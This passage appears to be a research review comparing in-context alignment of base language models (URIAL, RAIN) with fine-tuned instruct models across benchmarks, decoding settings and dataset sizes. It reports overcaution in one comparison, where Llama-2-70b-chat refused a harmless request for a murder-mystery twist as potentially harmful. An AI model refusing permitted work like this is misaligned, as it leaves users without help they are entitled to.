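Lin and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations. With the rules and only the energy demonstration, which contains no refusal, Llama-2-70B still scored 4.88 for safety, against 1.50 with the bare template, so the rules must account for much of the refusing at that size. The smaller Llama-2-7B gained more from examples. Going from three demonstrations to eight, with one of the additions about safety, raised its safety score from 4.29 to 4.97 but slightly lowered all its other scores. The exact choice of examples seems to matter little. A different set of three gave Mistral-7B an average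 of 4.64, against 4.63 for the original set.

The model can also copy the pattern where it does not fit. When asked for a creative twist for a murder mystery, Llama-2-70B with URIAL listed ten. The list format made the answer longer without adding much. In the last five twists, the killer turns out to be someone previously considered a victim, witness, suspect, red herring or minor character. GPT-4, acting as the judge, still gave the answer full marks on all five aspects and praised its ten "unique" ideas.

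In longer conversations, URIAL adds each earlier exchange to the prompt as if it were another demonstration. In a four-turn conversation about a Bloody Mary, Llama-2-7B kept track of the drink throughout. But the original demonstrations had all shown the start of a conversation, and three of the model's four answers began with "Hello!".

### Methods that act during or after generation

Prompting is one of several ways to change a model's behaviour without training it. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups these methods by whether they act before, during or after the model generates its answer. URIAL acts before generation, as do methods that rewrite the user's request or screen it for malicious content. Methods that act afterwards filter or revise the finished answer.

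Methods that act during generation change how the software picks the next token. Some combine the probabilities of a large base model with those of a much smaller instruct model, and others use a reward model to score possible continuations. These methods give finer control than a prompt, but they often need access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that sell access to closed models usually do not provide. The label "training-free" is also only partly accurate, because someone has to train the small instruct model or the reward model, even if the large model stays as it is.

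RAIN is a search method that avoids this extra model. Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, had the base model grade its own unfinished answers and go back when they looked harmful. RAIN builds an answer a few tokens at a time, as follows:

1. The model proposes several possible continuations, and the software picks one to explore.
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about whether the response so far is harmful. "Harmless" scores +1 and "harmful" scores −1. The software asks twice with the options swapped and averages the scores, in case the model favours one letter.
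3. The software uses this score to update its estimate for every step that led to the text. It also adjusts alternatives with a similar meaning.
4. The model proposes further continuations from that point, and the software rewinds to where the search began.
5. After enough rounds, the software commits to the continuation it has visited most and starts a new search from its end.

In the first step, the software picks the continuation $X$ with the highest value of

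$$v(X) + c\,p(X)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{X'} n(X')}}{1+n(X)}$$

$v(X)$ is the average score of the texts explored so far that begin with $X$. If "Robbing is" has led to "Robbing is illegal" and "Robbing is a serious offense", its value is the average of those two texts' scores. The second term encourages exploration. It is large when the base model gives $X$ a high probability $p(X)$ but the search has visited it few times, $n(X)$, compared with all the alternatives $X'$. The constant $c$, which was 2 in the experiments, sets the balance between the two terms.

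On a set of sensitive questions, RAIN raised the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model's share of harmless answers from 82% to 97%, as judged by GPT-4, without making the answers less helpful. When the model instead generated 500 ordinary answers and picked the best, the share reached only 88%. Grading partial answers, as RAIN does, therefore used computation much more efficiently than grading finished ones.

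Small models gained much less from RAIN because they are bad at evaluating their own text. LLaMA-7B recognised harmful answers with 52% accuracy, barely better than chance, and RAIN raised its share of harmless answers only from 64% to 69%. Accuracy was 81% for the 30-billion-parameter model and 98% for Llama-2-70B.

RAIN needs no example answers and no more memory than ordinary generation, but it took 4.36 times as long on LLaMA-30B, 3.95 times as long on LLaMA-65B and 3.78 times as long on Llama-2-70B. An answer that normally takes 5 seconds would take about 20, and every request would have this delay. To avoid the delay, Li and colleagues suggest using RAIN to produce training data and then fine-tuning on it.

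RAIN also improves only the quality its grading question covers, so a question about harmlessness won't make an answer well organised or complete. Lin and colleagues suggest combining RAIN with URIAL, which seems sensible because URIAL's prefix supplies the form of an answer and RAIN's search can catch harmful content that the prefix doesn't prevent.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

RAIN and URIAL both start from the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use when interacting with users. If that is right, a small number of good examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

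Zhou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the 65-billion-weight LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing dataset. The requests varied, but the answers shared the style of a helpful assistant.

People then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 new requests. They rated its answers as equal to or better than those of the April 2023 versions of GPT-4 in 43% of cases, Bard in 58% and OpenAI's DaVinci003 in 65%. LIMA, trained on only 1,000 examples, also generally beat a version of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000.

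In a separate test on a 7-billion-weight model, using up to 16 times as much data of the same kind from Stack Exchange did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the model's helpfulness. Better answers and a wider variety of requests did improve them.

LIMA's original 1,000 training examples were all single exchanges, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 multi-turn conversations and trained it again, it failed on 1 of 46 turns. Thirty conversations are unlikely to teach a model dialogue from scratch, so it probably had the ability already.

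LIMA is a fine-tuned model, so its success does not prove that prompting would work. Li and colleagues connected LIMA's result to prompting by arguing that a model should not need new weights to choose among formats it already has. URIAL was a direct test of that argument.

The LIMA results also depend on what the judges were looking for. People comparing two answers to a request for parenting advice will notice tone, organisation and completeness, but they are less likely to detect a difference in mathematical ability. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) compared a model trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a single task. The task-specific models did far better on school mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions. A model trained to chat well may therefore perform worse on such tasks than it could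 have with the same number of task-specific examples.

This does not quite refute the hypothesis, because the 1,000 mathematics examples may have brought out an ability from pre-training that the LIMA examples left unused. To decide between the two readings, researchers need to look at what fine-tuning changes or measure how much information it adds.

### Comparing the models token by token

Lin and colleagues took the first approach and compared base models with their fine-tuned versions one token at a time. They gave Llama-2-7b-chat a request and had it answer by always choosing the most probable token. Then, for each position in the answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer up to that point, and checked how highly it ranked the token that the chat model had written next.

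Across 1,000 requests, the base model ranked 77.7% of the chat model's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Lin and colleagues call the remaining 7.8% shifted tokens. The share was similar in two other pairs of models, at 4.8% for Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned version of the same Llama model, and 5.2% for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

Most of the shifted tokens related to style or safety, such as "Hello", "Thank", "However", "cannot" and the first part of "Remember". Factual words usually were not shifted. For example, when the chat model answered that the smallest dog breed is the Chihuahua and described its weight and length, the base model also ranked the breed's name and those details first. The end-of-text marker was often shifted too, which is consistent with base models' tendency to keep writing after an answer is complete. But part of that shift may come from the test itself, because the base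 model's template marks the end of an answer with backticks instead.

These results are good evidence that the two models share much of their knowledge. They are weaker evidence that the base model would have given a similar answer on its own, because at every position it was continuing text that the chat model had already written.

A few tokens at the start can separate a refusal from a harmful answer. Once an answer begins with an apology and a refusal to help, most of the rest is easy to predict, and the base model would choose nearly all the same tokens as the aligned model. But the base model on its own might never have started to refuse. With the bare template, the same Llama-2-7B scored only 1.57 for safety.

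The percentages are also less reassuring than they sound. In a 200-token answer, about 45 tokens would not be the base model's top prediction, and about 16 of those (7.8% of the answer) would be outside its top three. A different token at any of these points could lead to a different answer. Some agreement is inevitable, since much of any fluent text is word endings and common phrases that any decent language model can predict.

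However, the position of the shifts helps explain why prompts work. The two models differed most at the beginning of an answer and became steadily more alike after that. Lin and colleagues found that the base model could answer fluently if its answer already began with "Thank you for asking! The". URIAL's demonstrations make such an opening likely, and the opening then guides the rest. PICA, a method in the survey by Pan and colleagues, therefore uses demonstrations only for the first part of an answer. It records their effect on the model's internal state and uses that record to guide the rest without them.

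The answers the base model gave with URIAL's prompt are better evidence on this point than the token test, because the model wrote every token itself. Its scores rose from 2.90 to 4.33.

### How much information does it take?

A more recent paper tries to measure how much has to be added to a base model. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that the original hypothesis never defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats", so its supporters and critics have often argued about different claims. They replace these terms with the length of a computer program:

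$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta \,\}$$

$T$ is a task, $\delta$ is a target score and $\theta$ is the model's weights. $C$ is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise require a very long program need only a short one when a pre-trained model is available.

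Prompting and fine-tuning can be compared on the same scale by treating each as a program and measuring its size. A prompting program contains a short script and a compressed prompt. A fine-tuning program contains either compressed training examples, which it uses to train the model when it runs, or the trained weights of a LoRA adapter. The compression uses the model's own predictions, so text to which the model already assigns high probability takes up little space.

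The researchers tried many programs of each kind on SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and on Olmo3 models with 7 and 32 billion. Some of the shortest were very small:

| Task | Model | Program length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Olmo3-32B | 545 bytes | 72.2% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Olmo3-32B | 151 kB | 78.4% correct |
| English to French translation | Olmo3-7B | 499 bytes | 34.4 on the BLEU scale, up from 22.6 |
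| Explicit instructions (IFEval) | All three | Slightly over 1,250 kB | The best score found for each model |

The first result is the most persuasive. Without adaptation, none of the three base models solved more than 29.6% of the mathematics problems. 545 bytes, most of which are the script that runs the model, are too few to teach arithmetic. The ability must have been in the weights already, and the model mostly needed to be shown what was wanted. URIAL's prefix is also small by this measure, since at roughly 1 to 3 bits per token, its 1,011 tokens would compress to less than 400 bytes.

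Prompts worked best when the program had to be very short. With more space, training on a compressed set of examples did better, and adapters gave the best results among the longest programs. Adapters need more space because the program has to store their weights. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million weights, which take up about 6 MB at the usual 16 bits each.

The result for instruction following is less favourable to prompting. On IFEval, the closest of the three tasks to what an assistant does, reaching the best score took more than 10 million bits. At 1 to 3 bits per token, that is at least 3 million tokens, far too many for a practical prompt. A short prompt can still achieve part of the improvement, but these experiments provide no evidence that it can achieve all of it.

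All these lengths are upper limits. No procedure can find the shortest possible program in general, so a much shorter one may exist for any of the tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also could not measure how long a program would have to be without a pre-trained model, so the claim that such programs are very long is plausible but still an assumption.

Raghavendra and colleagues, and Lambert in his book on human feedback, took the hypothesis to mean that performance should level off after a few examples, and pointed out that it often does not. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use their definition to reply that a short program may reach a good score even if the best score needs a much longer one. In an extreme case from their own results, SmolLM3 reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6.2 GB, roughly the size of the whole model.

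The other critics, Chen and colleagues, had counted knowledge as superficial only if training the output layer alone let a model use it, and they found that reasoning tasks required training more than that layer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried output-layer training on Olmo3-7B. It produced neither short programs nor high scores, so its failure on reasoning is weak evidence about whether other small changes would work.

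These replies are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis harder to test. The researchers decline to say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for adaptation to count as superficial. A supporter can therefore cite the 545-byte program and a critic the 6.2 GB one, since both fit the new definition. That definition also drops the original claim that alignment teaches only format, the part Raghavendra and colleagues had most reason to doubt. Lin and colleagues cautioned from the start that fine-tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

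## Does a prompted base model reach the level of a fully trained assistant?

A prompted base model can come close to an instruct model on a single ordinary question, but it usually falls behind in longer conversations and on requests with strict requirements. URIAL beat two 2023 instruct models on a test built by its own developers. Later researchers compared nine pairs of models on MT-Bench. The instruct model had the higher average score in every pair, and most of the difference came from the second turn.

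### URIAL on its own test

Lin and colleagues' just-eval-instruct set contains 1,000 instructions: 420 from AlpacaEval, 300 from LIMA, 80 from MT-Bench, and 100 from each of two collections of harmful requests. Its scores are averages of the six marks from 1 to 5.

| Base model | With URIAL | Developer's instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

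Mistral-7B prompted with URIAL scored higher than its instruct version on all six measures, with the largest gap on depth (4.18 against 3.89) and the smallest on clarity. Llama-2-70B with URIAL scored higher than its fine-tuned version on every measure except safety (4.96 against 5.00). The weakest of the three base models did worse than its fine-tuned version, and Lin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning matters less when the base model is well pre-trained.

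Human evaluators compared answers to 100 instructions and rated most pairs as ties. For Mistral, they preferred URIAL's answer in 20.0% of comparisons and the instruct model's in 8.9%, with 71.1% ties. For Llama-2-70B, they preferred URIAL's answer in 16.5% and the fully trained model's in 8.4%, with 75.1% ties. GPT-4's scores also favored URIAL, but its leads of 8 to 11 points with human evaluators could be partly chance on so small a sample.

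Llama-2-70B with URIAL also came within 0.06 of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which averaged 4.80. The gap was this small largely because URIAL's answers scored higher on engagement (4.85 against 4.61), as one might expect from its friendly prompt. GPT-4 scored higher on helpfulness, factuality and depth, and its lead roughly doubles when engagement is excluded. Lin and colleagues also found that the open models, with or without URIAL, were weaker than OpenAI's on coding, mathematics and science.

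Mistral-7B-Instruct answered incorrectly that Facebook had not changed its name, while the prompted base model correctly named Meta. Llama-2-70b-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery on the grounds that it might promote harm. Lin and colleagues attribute the first failure to knowledge lost in fine-tuning and the second to oversensitive safety training.

Their set-up may have made the second kind of failure more common. They ran each instruct model with the system prompt its developer recommended, and the one for Llama-2-chat puts heavy emphasis on safety. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, tested the Llama-2-chat models on MT-Bench with and without that prompt. The prompt lowered the 7-billion-weight model's score from 5.71 to 4.99 and the 70-billion-weight model's from 6.31 to 5.91. Without it, URIAL might not have kept its 0.07 lead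 over Llama-2-70b-chat.

### The same prompt on MT-Bench

MT-Bench supplied only 8% of just-eval-instruct. Zhao and colleagues compared URIAL with official instruct models on all of MT-Bench, and included newer and larger base models. OpenAI gave them access to GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 before assistant training.

| Base model | URIAL, turn 1 | URIAL, turn 2 | URIAL, average | Instruct, turn 1 | Instruct, turn 2 | Instruct, average |
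|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 3.91 | 4.83 | 7.14 | 5.91 | 6.53 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.11 | 7.37 | 7.03 | 7.20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 4.65 | 5.75 | 8.29 | 7.42 | 7.86 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 6.40 | 8.96 | 8.51 | 8.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 6.13 | 8.27 | 7.73 | 8.00 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 6.67 | 7.31 | 6.39 | 6.85 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 5.55 | 6.27 | 8.06 | 7.21 | 7.64 |
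| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 7.14 | 7.71 | 8.78 | 8.25 | 8.52 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 | 5.04 | 6.50 | 8.96 | 9.03 | 8.99 |

Seven of the nine URIAL scores come from URIAL's own public code repository, so careless reproduction does not explain the results. On the first turn, URIAL still wins for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, the two base models it had won with on just-eval-instruct. It loses on the first turn for the other seven models, and on the second turn for all nine.

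Across the nine pairs, the instruct models lead by an average of 0.84 on the first turn and 2.04 on the second, so about 70% of the gap comes from the second turn. GPT-4-Base is the extreme case, trailing by 1.00 on the first turn and 3.99 on the second. Zhao and colleagues suspect that URIAL does badly on the second turn because its demonstrations are all single exchanges.

The table also suggests why the original result did not last. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the instruct model's average rose from 7.20 to 8.74, while the prompted base model's fell from 7.11 to 6.40. Much the same happened between the two versions of Mistral-7B. URIAL matched the instruct models of 2023, but developers then got better at making them. Its demonstrations may also suit the newer base models less well, since Lin and colleagues chose them using the older ones.

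For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was largest in mathematics (3.25 with URIAL against 6.50) and in extracting information from a text (5.95 against 8.78). It was smallest in science and the humanities, where a good answer is mostly a well-organised explanation. The pattern was nearly the opposite for GPT-4-Base, which trailed by only 0.82 in mathematics but by 4.02 in the humanities. Its humanities score of 5.93 was lower than the 8.08 of Llama-2-7B with URIAL. GPT-4-Base surely contains more knowledge of the humanities than Llama-2-7B, so something about the prompt or the two-turn format must have kept that knowledge out of its answers.

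### How much comes from the decoding settings

Decoding settings determine how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities. The most important is the temperature $T$. If the model gives token $i$ the raw score $z_i$, the software picks it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$, these are the model's own probabilities. As $T$ approaches 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. Top-p restricts the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given total, and a value of 1 removes the restriction. A repetition penalty above 1 lowers the scores of tokens already in the text.

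URIAL's code uses a temperature of 0, a top-p of 1 and a repetition penalty of 1.15. MT-Bench normally varies the temperature by question type and uses no repetition penalty. Zhao and colleagues ran the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 with URIAL's settings, and it scored 6.61 on the first turn without URIAL's prompt and 7.00 with it. On this test, the settings alone therefore produced most of the gain that had seemed to come from the prompt's three demonstrations.

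Greedy decoding and the repetition penalty probably help by keeping the model on topic. Suppose that at each step a base model puts 1% of its probability on tokens that would lead the answer astray. Sampling at temperature 1, it has an 87% chance of picking at least one of them in a 200-token answer, and it then continues from the mistake. Greedy decoding avoids these tokens but tends to make a base model repeat itself, which the repetition penalty discourages.

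With URIAL's prompt, the base model's score stayed about the same under almost all sampling settings and dropped only at temperature 1 with no top-p limit. The instruct model did well under all of them, apparently because fine-tuning had moved enough probability away from bad tokens that even unrestricted sampling rarely picked one. Sampling settings therefore need more care when deploying a base model than when deploying an instruct model.

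The effect of decoding looks much smaller on AlpacaEval 2.0, where prompts matter more. Without demonstrations, Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B each won about 3% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, after correction for length. URIAL raised these rates to 8.2% and 7.3%. A base model with good decoding settings can thus write answers that a judge scores at 6 or 7 out of 10 and still lose nearly every direct comparison with a strong assistant.

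### Which parts of the prompt matter

Zhao and colleagues tested every subset of URIAL's three demonstrations on Mistral-7B-v0.2, with and without the rules. More demonstrations raised the first-turn score and lowered the second-turn score. The rules made no clear difference to either.

Huang and colleagues similarly divided the prompt into headings and other markup, rules, and demonstrations, and tested these parts on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the answers to 200 of the just-eval-instruct items. The 70-billion-parameter model averaged 2.12 with none of the parts, 4.73 with demonstrations alone and 4.83 with all three. With headings and rules but no demonstrations, it averaged 3.81, which is below the 7-billion-parameter model's lowest score with demonstrations (4.19). With rules alone, the largest model scored lower than with none of the parts, and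 its answers averaged 8 words.

The rules do affect safety, which MT-Bench hardly tests. When Huang and colleagues added the rules, without the markup, to the demonstrations for the 7-billion-weight model, safety rose from 4.17 to 5.00 and helpfulness fell from 4.36 to 4.25. The largest model scored 4.99 for safety with the demonstrations alone, and adding the rules did not reduce its helpfulness.

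Researchers had earlier found that demonstrations for classification tasks work almost as well with random labels as with correct ones. If that were true here, the content of URIAL's answers would hardly matter. Zhao and colleagues checked by rearranging the questions and answers in the prompt. They used the three URIAL demonstrations, and then six, adding three more that a search had selected. These are the first-turn scores on MT-Bench:

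| What the prompt contains | Mistral-7B-v0.2, 3 examples | Llama-3.1-8B, 3 examples | Mistral-7B-v0.2, 6 examples | Llama-3.1-8B, 6 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
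| Random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

With three examples, the answers alone did almost as well as the complete pairs. The model could evidently pick up the style without seeing the questions, which fits the idea that URIAL mostly supplies a format. But mismatched pairs, which set a pattern of answering something other than the question, did worse than no demonstrations in nearly every case. The harm was usually greater with six examples. Llama-3.1-8B fell to 2.13, on a scale whose minimum is 1, when the answers were shifted by one place.

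Matching each answer to its correct request also helped more with six examples than with three. Llama-3.1-8B's gain over answers alone rose from 0.12 to 0.83. Good demonstrations therefore probably convey something about how an answer should relate to its request, as well as how it should look.

An instruct model gets no such benefit. URIAL's prompt lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2's score from 7.92 to 7.58 on the first turn and from 7.18 to 6.48 on the second. When the prompt contained only the example questions, the model's first-turn score dropped to 4.29, partly because it sometimes tried to answer all of them.

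### Demonstrations with two turns

If the model does worse on the second turn because each demonstration has only one turn, longer demonstrations should help. Zhao and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o write a follow-up question and answer for each example and adding them to the prompts. The additional examples came from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 requests and answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote by combining pairs of skills, such as digital proficiency and developing training programmes.

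| Prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, turn 2 | Llama-3.1-8B, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.68 | 5.17 |
| URIAL | 5.55 | 5.31 |
| URIAL with two-turn demonstrations | 5.68 | 6.44 |
| URIAL and three labelled two-turn SkillMix examples | 6.31 | 6.71 |
| None (instruct model) | 7.21 | 7.73 |

The best prompt closed 58% of the second-turn gap for Llama-3.1-8B and 46% for Mistral-7B-v0.2. First-turn scores also rose slightly, which brought Llama-3.1-8B's overall average to 6.97, still about a point below the instruct model's. Adding labels giving the number of single-turn or multi-turn examples that came next raised the second-turn score by about 0.3 to 0.4. Using six SkillMix examples instead of three did not help.

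So the lack of two-turn demonstrations explains a large part, but not all, of the second-turn weakness. The rest may be because the follow-ups are hard. Many of them impose a new constraint on the first answer, and a base model has to apply it to its own text while the prompt still steers it toward a fresh answer in the usual style.

### More demonstrations, or better ones

Recent models accept far longer prompts than URIAL's. Mistral-7B-v0.2 can fit about 50 SkillMix examples in its prompt, and Llama-3.1-8B can fit more than 200. Zhao and colleagues added increasing numbers of randomly chosen single-turn examples and repeated each test with five different draws.

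First-turn scores rose at 3, 10 and 20 examples, with no clear benefit beyond 30. On Llama-3.1-8B, they declined slightly after 100. Second-turn scores kept falling and eventually dropped below those of the base model with no demonstrations. By contrast, others have found that adding many more examples to the prompt keeps helping on tasks such as translation and summarisation. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that a model can infer a response style from demonstrations, but that the signal is too weak for the model to benefit from hundreds of them.

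Choosing examples with a greedy search worked better than simply adding more. The researchers added each of 100 random SkillMix examples in turn to URIAL's three, ran MT-Bench on each resulting prompt with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and kept the best example as the fourth demonstration. They then searched for a fifth and a sixth in the same way, dropping low-scoring candidates each round to save money. GPT-4 judged the final prompts.

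Adding a fourth demonstration raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.61, which closed half the gap to the instruct model's 8.27 and equaled the best score from any number of random examples. Adding a fifth and sixth raised it to 7.81. Mistral-7B-v0.2 rose from 7.00 to 7.52 with one added demonstration and did not improve beyond that.

These gains are probably somewhat inflated. The search picked the highest of 100 noisy scores, and the reported score comes from the same 80 conversations, so some of the winner's advantage would have been luck or a good fit to those questions. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a fairer check because it was not used in the search. On that benchmark, the first addition raised Llama-3.1-8B from 7.3% to 8.6% but lowered Mistral-7B-v0.2 from 8.2% to 7.5%.

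Random SkillMix examples did much better on AlpacaEval than the searched prompts. With three examples, the win rate was 12.5% for Mistral-7B-v0.2 and 11.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, and with ten it was about 15% for both. This may be because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the SkillMix answers and is also AlpacaEval's baseline and the basis of its judge. The examples could therefore teach a base model the style that this judge scores highly. If so, the best prompt differs between the two benchmarks partly because their judges reward different styles.

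The best demonstrations also depend on the base model. Zhao and colleagues tested examples that a search had found for Mistral-7B-v0.2 on a long-context version of Llama-2-7B and on Mixtral-8x22B. Some combinations improved the scores and others lowered them. Huang and colleagues replaced URIAL's three answers with ones written by GPT-4, which helped the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 in almost every configuration but hurt the two smaller models in every configuration. A developer who changes base models may therefore have to choose the demonstrations again.

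### Knowledge, tools and explicit instructions

Chat benchmarks cover only part of what an assistant does. Huang and colleagues tested Llama-2 models on MT-Bench and three other kinds of benchmark. Natural Questions consists of factual questions, T-Eval tests the separate steps of using software tools, such as planning and choosing the right tool, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

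They also fine-tuned the base models with QLoRA, once on LIMA's 1,000 examples and once on about 56,000 Alpaca examples generated by GPT-4. The study thus compares prompting with both inexpensive fine-tuning and Meta's chat models. MT-Bench scores are out of 10, and the other scores are percentages or points out of 100.

| Test | Weights | Base, no prompt | URIAL | QLoRA, LIMA | QLoRA, Alpaca | Llama-2-chat |
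|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 7B | 30.7 | 27.5 | 18.2 | 20.3 | 18.6 |
| Natural Questions | 70B | 42.2 | 34.3 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 29.4 |
| T-Eval | 7B | | 28.0 | 8.6 | 21.6 | 31.1 |
| T-Eval | 70B | | 46.9 | 17.6 | 42.6 | 41.3 |
| MT-Bench | 7B | 2.24 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 4.02 | 5.71 |
| MT-Bench | 70B | 3.46 | 5.34 | 4.68 | 4.83 | 6.31 |
| IFEval | 7B | 26.5 | 20.6 | 21.3 | 27.4 | 41.5 |
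| IFEval | 70B | 30.9 | 31.1 | 31.0 | 43.5 | 45.5 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that prompting beats fine-tuning on knowledge and tool use. The knowledge result calls for caution because Natural Questions counted an answer as correct only if the right words appeared in its first sentence, so a chat model that begins with a pleasantry can fail even if the correct answer follows. The scoring is also sensitive to the prompt's format. In URIAL's own results, removing headings and other markup from the prompt cut the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 27.5 to 17.8, though this can't have changed the knowledge stored in the model.

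The tool result has a similar weakness. On the 13-billion-weight model, URIAL scored 45.5 with one style of markup and 35.7 with another, while the chat model scored 39.8, so which one scored higher depended on the markup. At 70 billion weights, though, both URIAL variants beat the chat model, one by 16.6 points. The test had only 100 items. The QLoRA models scored at or near zero on some steps even at 70 billion weights, which looks more like a failure to produce the required output format than an inability to reason about tools.

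Prompting did worst on IFEval. URIAL lowered the scores of the two smaller base models and barely changed the largest. A 7-billion-weight chat model beat the prompted 70-billion-weight model by 10.4 points. URIAL probably did poorly because its three demonstrations push every answer toward one pattern, which can violate an instruction that asks for something else. None of the demonstrations includes a constraint on form.

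How URIAL compared with QLoRA depended on model size and training data. On IFEval, URIAL was about level with the LIMA-trained models at every size. On MT-Bench, it was level with them on the smaller models and ahead on the largest. The Alpaca-trained models beat URIAL on IFEval at every size, by 12.4 points on the largest. They were trained on 56,000 examples, while URIAL used three, so this result is weak evidence about whether fine-tuning or prompting makes better use of each example.

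### Newer base models

A limited search found no repeat of URIAL's test on base models released in 2025 or 2026. The results could easily be different now, because the line between base and instruct models has become less clear. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that training on the outputs of other models "cannot be excluded" for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a cleaner example of a base model. Recent web text includes many chatbot conversations, and developers may also add instruction data deliberately. A base model trained on thousands of such conversations should need less prompting to continue one.

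*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) provides the closest recent evidence, though it is indirect. It compares sample answers from Qwen3 and Llama-3 base models. The Qwen3 models wrote coherent numbered lists and kept to a persona, while the Llama-3 models often repeated general definitions or echoed the prompt. The examples are selected and unscored, but they suggest that some newer base models start much closer to an assistant's behaviour.

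*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measures how well a model's probabilities agree with reference preferences between pairs of answers. Qwen2.5 instruct models still scored higher than their base models at all four sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion weights. With a chat template, the 7-billion-weight instruct model scored 0.78 and its base model scored 0.73. However, the base models had no demonstrations, and none of the models had to write an answer.

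Developers of instruct models now put far more work into preference training and reinforcement learning than they did in 2023. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, instruct models improved much faster than prompted base models did. The gap on MT-Bench-style conversations has probably grown, unless the newest base models respond to a prompt far better than the Llama 3 base model did.

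## Given the same examples, which method learns more?

With a few dozen example answers or fewer, prompting improves a base model's answers to single questions at least as much as fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning works better with thousands of examples, and it gives better answers to follow-up questions at every dataset size. These results come mainly from one 2024 comparison, which probably updated all the model's weights rather than using LoRA. The most direct test of LoRA against prompting on equal data used classification, which is quite different from what an assistant does.

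### The same chat data in the prompt and in the weights

Zhao and colleagues took random examples from SkillMix, the set of 4,000 requests and answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. They put some in the prompt of a base model and fine-tuned the same model on an equal number. The prompts held 3 to 50 examples for Mistral-7B-v0.2 and 3 to 250 for Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts prompts four times as long. The training sets ranged from 3 examples to all 4,000. The researchers tested each prompt size with five random draws. They ran each training size five times for Mistral and three times for Llama, because of the cost.

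On the first turn of MT-Bench, fine-tuning and prompting scored almost the same on Mistral with 3 to 50 examples. Fine-tuning kept improving as the training set grew further. About 50 examples fill Mistral's context window, so prompting has no results beyond that point and the two methods can't be compared there.

Llama-3.1-8B could fit many more examples in its prompt, and prompting outperformed fine-tuning on this model with 3 to 30 examples. Prompting achieved its best first-turn scores with 20 to 30 examples. Fine-tuning needed 2,000 or 4,000 to match them, roughly a hundred times as many. Still, training on a handful of examples worked better than one might expect. The researchers saw no overfitting after six passes over the same three answers, which could easily have taught the model to repeat them.

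The Llama result depends partly on the training recipe. Zhao and colleagues kept each base model's learning rate the same for every training set size. They made 6 passes over sets of up to 300 examples, mostly in batches of 8, and 15 passes over larger sets in batches of 128. This updated the weights about 12 times with 3 examples, about 230 times with 300, and only about 120 times with 1,000. The runs with 20 or 30 examples may have stopped before the model had learned all it could from them. A better recipe might narrow prompting's lead, and might close it with fewer than 2,000 examples.

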